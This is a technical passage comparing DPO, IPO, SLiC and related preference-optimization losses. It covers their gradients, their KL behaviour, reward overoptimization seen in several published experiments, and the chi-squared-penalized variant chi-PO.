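Let z be β times the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's. DPO's loss on a labelled pair is −log σ(z), and IPO's, multiplied by β², is (z − ½)². The experiments below also include SLiC, a method that uses the hinge loss max(0, 1 − z). The table gives the slope of each loss, where a negative slope means that training widens the gap:

| | z = 0 | z = 0.5 | z = 2 | z = 5 |
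|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (logistic) | −0.500 | −0.378 | −0.119 | −0.007 |
| SLiC (hinge) | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| IPO (squared) | −1 | 0 | 3 | 9 |

If a pair has only one label, logistic loss keeps falling as the gap z widens, though by less and less. Under plain gradient descent, each further unit of z takes roughly e times as many steps as the one before. But at β = 0.01, one unit of z is 100 units of log-ratio, so even a slow drift in z can change the policy drastically. Squared loss rises once z passes one half, which pushes the gap back.

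With enough training at the same β, DPO should therefore drive labelled pairs further apart than IPO. Short runs at a small β may end before this difference appears. At β = 0.001, IPO's target is a log-ratio gap of 500, and while the gap is still in the tens, each loss has nearly the same slope as it had at the start.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, show that smooth losses of this kind all resemble squared loss while the policy is close to the reference. For DPO the approximation is

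−log σ(z) ≈ log 2 − z/2 + z²/8

which is smallest at z = 2, four times IPO's target. DPO at β = 0.4 therefore starts out like IPO at β = 0.1, and an experiment that gives both methods the same β gives IPO a stronger penalty.

### Why a finite target need not limit the KL

The z² term in this approximation holds the policy near the reference, but like DRO's penalty, it is computed only on the recorded responses, while the KL is computed on the policy's own responses. Tang and colleagues tracked both quantities while training a summarization model with squared loss. Near the reference, the KL rose from about 0.3 to 30 as the penalty on recorded pairs rose from about 0.03 to 3. When β was small and the policy moved further away, the penalty predicted the KL poorly.

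In the worst case, the two are unrelated. A policy that fits every recorded pair can still favor an unseen response, as in the example with data on only A and B. If that response has probability e^(−100) under the reference policy, the KL can be close to 100.

A finite target also limits how far a judge's bias can shift the policy, but it doesn't correct the bias. Hu and colleagues proved that IPO and DPO face a trade-off between improving the policy on prompts where the reference model is weak and preserving performance where it is strong. The same trade-off holds for every loss on the log-ratio gap that either always decreases or decreases to a minimum and then increases.

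### Win rates that rise and then fall

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR summarization with DPO, IPO and SLiC. They used seven values of β for each combination of model size and method, and saved four intermediate checkpoints and the final model. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

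With all three losses, the win rate rose, peaked and then fell as the KL from the starting model grew. With a small β, most runs of the 6.9-billion-parameter model did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse as the KL continued to rise. Overoptimization therefore doesn't require repeated passes over the same pairs. The 1-billion-parameter models reached much higher KLs at the same settings and began to get worse almost immediately.

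The curve that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found for reinforcement learning also fitted these results. The curve is d · (a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL and a and b are constants, and it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). It had half the error of a quadratic in the KL, but a quadratic in d did about as well, so the results are stronger evidence for a rise and fall than for this particular formula.

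IPO generally reached lower KLs than the other two losses at the same β and seemed less prone to overoptimization. At 6.9 billion parameters, it showed little or none. Rafailov and colleagues connect this to Azar and colleagues' argument that DPO doesn't enforce its KL penalty effectively.

The lower KL is weak evidence for that argument, because the same β means a stronger penalty in IPO than in DPO. The paper writes IPO's loss as (z − 1)², which doubles the usual target, but that target is still half the value at which DPO's approximate loss is smallest. The lack of a decline at 6.9 billion parameters is also ambiguous, because squared loss may have protected quality, or IPO may not have moved far enough from the reference in the seven settings for quality to fall. Deciding between these explanations requires comparing the two losses' win rates at the same KL.

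The training statistics barely predicted the decline. For DPO and SLiC, the share of held-out pairs that the policy ranked correctly, measured by its log-ratios, had almost no relation to its win rate. For IPO, the two were weakly and positively related, but only because larger models did better on both, and the relation vanished among models of the same size. The loss predicted win rate no better, so a developer can't tell when to stop training by watching how well the policy fits the preferences.

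Response length explains some of the overoptimization. When Rafailov and colleagues regressed the log-ratios of a model's own responses on their length, length accounted for more of the variation in smaller models and in those with tighter KL budgets. They suggest that a model with little capacity or a tight KL budget relies on the simplest feature that separates preferred responses from rejected ones. But correcting for length did not stop the 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate from falling at high KL, and may have made the fall worse.

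To check that the cause wasn't specific to large language models, they trained a small recurrent network to choose paths through a tree with three options at each step. The data contained one preference between two paths, and the network first learned to imitate the preferred one. Training with DPO, IPO or SLiC then moved substantial probability to paths outside the data and made the paths in the data less likely.

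### Six losses compared at the same KL

Tang and colleagues compared losses across a range of KLs in a setting like that of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the gold standard for summarization. They trained policies with six losses, many values of β and two learning rates. Each policy trained for 20,000 steps, and they measured its win rate against a fixed policy every 2,000 steps.

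| Loss | Formula | Slope once z passes 1 | Typical KL at the same large β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared (IPO) | (z − 1)² | positive | lowest |
| Truncated squared | max(0, 1 − z)² | zero | lowest |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − z) | zero | middle |
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e^(−z)) | negative | highest |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | negative | highest |
| Savage | 1/(1 + e^z)² | negative | highest |

The truncated squared loss does not penalize overshooting, yet it kept the KL about as low as IPO's loss did. The exponential loss has the same ratio of curvature to slope as squared loss at z = 0, but its KL was similar to DPO's. This suggests that squared loss keeps the KL low at a given β because its gradient reaches zero at a finite gap, and that the penalty beyond that gap adds little.

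The difference disappeared when policies were compared at the same KL. For every loss, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased, with a peak of about the same height at about the same KL. The choice of β mattered more than the choice of loss. Squared and truncated squared loss did best with β near 1, while the others mostly did best near 10. (With the target of one half used elsewhere for IPO, its best β would be near 0.5.) In a separate test, PaLM 2 judged 2,000 summaries and rated the six losses about equally.

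These results favor the explanation that IPO did better in the Pythia experiments because its stronger penalty kept it closer to the reference. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) uses *Generalized Preference Optimization* as its basis for expecting its findings about IPO to carry over, to some extent, to other losses.

The comparison depends on knowing the gold win rate at every checkpoint. A developer without that information has to guess β and a stopping time, so a loss that is less sensitive to a bad guess could be useful even if its best result is no better. The evidence that IPO is less sensitive is limited to large β, where it kept the KL lower. At small β, the six losses had nearly the same median KL.

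### Three rounds on Mistral-7B

Repeated rounds test the finite target more severely, because a policy that becomes the next round's reference can move the full distance again. In the three-round comparison by Wu and colleagues described earlier, where PairRM chose and labelled the pairs, the AlpacaEval 2.0 results for each round show how DPO and IPO fell behind SPPO:

| Round | DPO: corrected win rate | DPO: length | IPO: corrected win rate | IPO: length | SPPO: corrected win rate | SPPO: length |
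|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.81 | 1,723 | 23.78 | 1,693 | 24.79 | 1,855 |
| 2 | 24.23 | 2,028 | 21.08 | 2,660 | 26.89 | 2,019 |
| 3 | 22.30 | 2,189 | 20.06 | 2,760 | 28.53 | 2,163 |

The untrained model scored 17.11, and its answers averaged 1,676 characters. IPO and DPO were level after one round. IPO then lost 3.7 points while its answers grew by 63 percent, and DPO lost 1.5 points while its answers grew by 27 percent. SPPO's answers became about as long as DPO's, but its win rate rose in every round.

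PairRM, by contrast, rated each new IPO model above the one before, IPO above DPO in every round, and IPO's third-round model above SPPO's. The proxy score kept improving while the GPT-4 score fell, which is overoptimization in the ordinary sense, and it happened under squared loss. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a bias toward long answers in PairRM. They also chose the settings for DPO and IPO by PairRM's win rate on held-out prompts, so the tuning would have favored a model that exploited this bias.

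The length correction accounts for much of the decline. Without it, IPO's win rate rose from 20.8 to 23.4 percent and then fell to 22.5. However, long answers don't always bring a low corrected score. Snorkel's public DPO model wrote almost as much as the final IPO model, at 2,736 characters, but had a corrected win rate of 26.4 percent.

The paper's text reports a corrected win rate of 25.45 percent and an average length of 2,654 characters for IPO, but neither number appears in its table, where IPO's best result is 23.78 percent. If the 25.45 figure came from a later or better-tuned run, IPO's decline would be less certain, though SPPO would still lead by three points.

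Tests with fixed answers don't show an advantage for logistic loss over squared loss. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the starting model scored 41.9 percent. After three rounds, DPO, which uses logistic loss, scored 32.3 percent, while IPO and SPPO, which use squared losses, scored 37.5 and 42.7 percent. IPO lost less than DPO on mathematics, although it lost more on open-ended requests.

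Wu and colleagues also argue that SPPO did not overoptimize against PairRM, because choosing the best of 16 responses by PairRM's score raised SPPO's corrected win rate from 28.5 to 32.1 percent, so PairRM could still pick out better answers among the trained model's responses. They didn't report the same test for their IPO models, so we can't tell whether it would have detected the problem there.

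The experiment is good evidence that squared loss alone doesn't prevent overoptimization, since IPO declined and SPPO did not. It is much weaker evidence for ranking DPO and IPO, because it rests on one series of runs for each method, with settings chosen using a biased judge.

### DPO and IPO with equal tuning

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, gave eight methods the same starting models, the same stored pairs and a similar search over β and the learning rate. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days. The table gives the best result for DPO and IPO in each setting, and the β that produced it:

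| Model and task | Measure | DPO | IPO | Best β, DPO | Best β, IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, TL;DR | GPT-4o win rate | 91.2 | 91.4 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval 2, corrected | 11.4 | 11.2 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval 2, corrected | 26.8 | 28.2 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | average accuracy | 30.2 | 30.0 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
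| Qwen2.5 14B, mathematics | average accuracy | 32.8 | 32.3 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

Neither loss is consistently better. IPO's lead with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model shrinks from 1.4 points to 0.9 if we average the scores of each method's three best configurations, and those scores vary by up to a point. On MT-Bench, with Kimi K2.5 as the judge, the same model scored 5.31 with DPO and 5.22 with IPO. With Mistral 7B, IPO had the highest corrected AlpacaEval score of all eight methods.

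In every row, IPO did best at a smaller β than DPO, by a factor of 2 to 10. The approximation by Tang and colleagues predicts a β smaller by a factor of 4, which is within this range. A comparison at one shared β could therefore have made either loss look better, depending on the β chosen.

Judge bias can't explain the tie on mathematics, because the tests have definite answers. Length normalization can't explain it either, because Gorbatovski and colleagues used the total log-probability of a response for both DPO and IPO. Three of the other methods, SimPO, ORPO and ASFT, divide by length. On the 8-billion-parameter model, SimPO and ORPO scored 27.7 and 28.3, close to IPO, but ASFT had the lowest score, at 20.8. Dividing by length evidently doesn't account for the difference between good and bad methods in this experiment.

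Whether a method compares the two responses or treats each separately mattered more. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO depend only on the difference between the winner's score and the loser's, while the other four methods set a target for each response's score or push each score up or down separately. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the first four averaged 5.1 points higher on AlpacaEval. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that the other methods use up capacity moving both scores for a prompt up or down together, which doesn't help to rank the responses. In a small simulation, the gap appeared for networks of intermediate size and vanished for those large enough to both shift the scores and rank the responses.

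Cal-DPO, one of the four weaker methods, combines a logistic term with separate squared errors for the winner and the loser, the same errors that SPPO uses with binary labels. If separate targets were the main reason that SPPO beat IPO, we might expect them to help Cal-DPO too, but it scored 23.2 while DPO scored 26.8. Separate targets may help only when the policy generates new responses each round, or SPPO's estimated win rates may have mattered more. The study used stored pairs throughout, so it can't distinguish these possibilities.

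The tie between DPO and IPO also seems to conflict with experiments by Sun and colleagues, in which squared loss scored about six points below logistic loss on stored responses, but the two studies tested different targets. Sun and colleagues' squared loss fitted differences in reward, whereas IPO fits one fixed margin. For binary labels, the careful comparisons agree that tuned squared and logistic losses perform about equally well.

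These results are less informative about training without good tuning. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained for one pass over the pairs and looked for each method's peak performance, which selects the configurations that overoptimized least. This design could miss a difference between the losses that appears when a developer trains too long or uses a judge that shares the bias in the labels.

### A stronger penalty than KL

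Squared and logistic losses use the same log-ratio, which comes from the KL penalty. Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that this penalty is too weak to prevent overfitting. Their method, χPO, keeps DPO's logistic loss but adds a χ² divergence to the penalty, the same squared measure that appeared in the analysis of Kimi's mean-reward shortcut.

The KL penalty can be small even when the policy shifts heavily toward a response with an inflated reward, because KL grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the new policy and the reference policy. Suppose a response has a reference probability of 1 in 10,000. It seldom appears in the data, so a few odd labels can badly inflate its estimated reward. If that estimate is 10 while every other response has a reward of 0, the tilted policy at β = 1 gives the response a probability of 0.69, and the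 KL penalty is only 5.7.

Half the χ² divergence for the same shift is about 2,400. If we add β times that amount to the usual penalty, the best policy satisfies

β · [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) + log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))] = r(x,y) + a constant for the prompt

The bracket contains both the ratio and its logarithm, so the ratio now grows roughly linearly with a large reward instead of exponentially. The overrated response ends up with a probability of about 0.0009. Replacing the log-ratio with this bracket is the one-line change that turns DPO into χPO.

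Huang and colleagues describe the effect as pessimism under uncertainty, since the policy gives less weight to high rewards for responses that the reference rarely produces. They prove a kind of guarantee for χPO that offline DPO lacks, in which the amount of data needed depends on how well the data cover the policy one wants to match, rather than every policy.

The guarantee still requires relevant data, since comparisons of only A and B leave C's probability undetermined under χPO as well. The χ² penalty also lowers the average reward when the high reward is correct. If the rare response in the example really has a reward of 10, the penalty keeps its probability below one in a thousand, and the policy's average reward is about 0.009 instead of 6.9.
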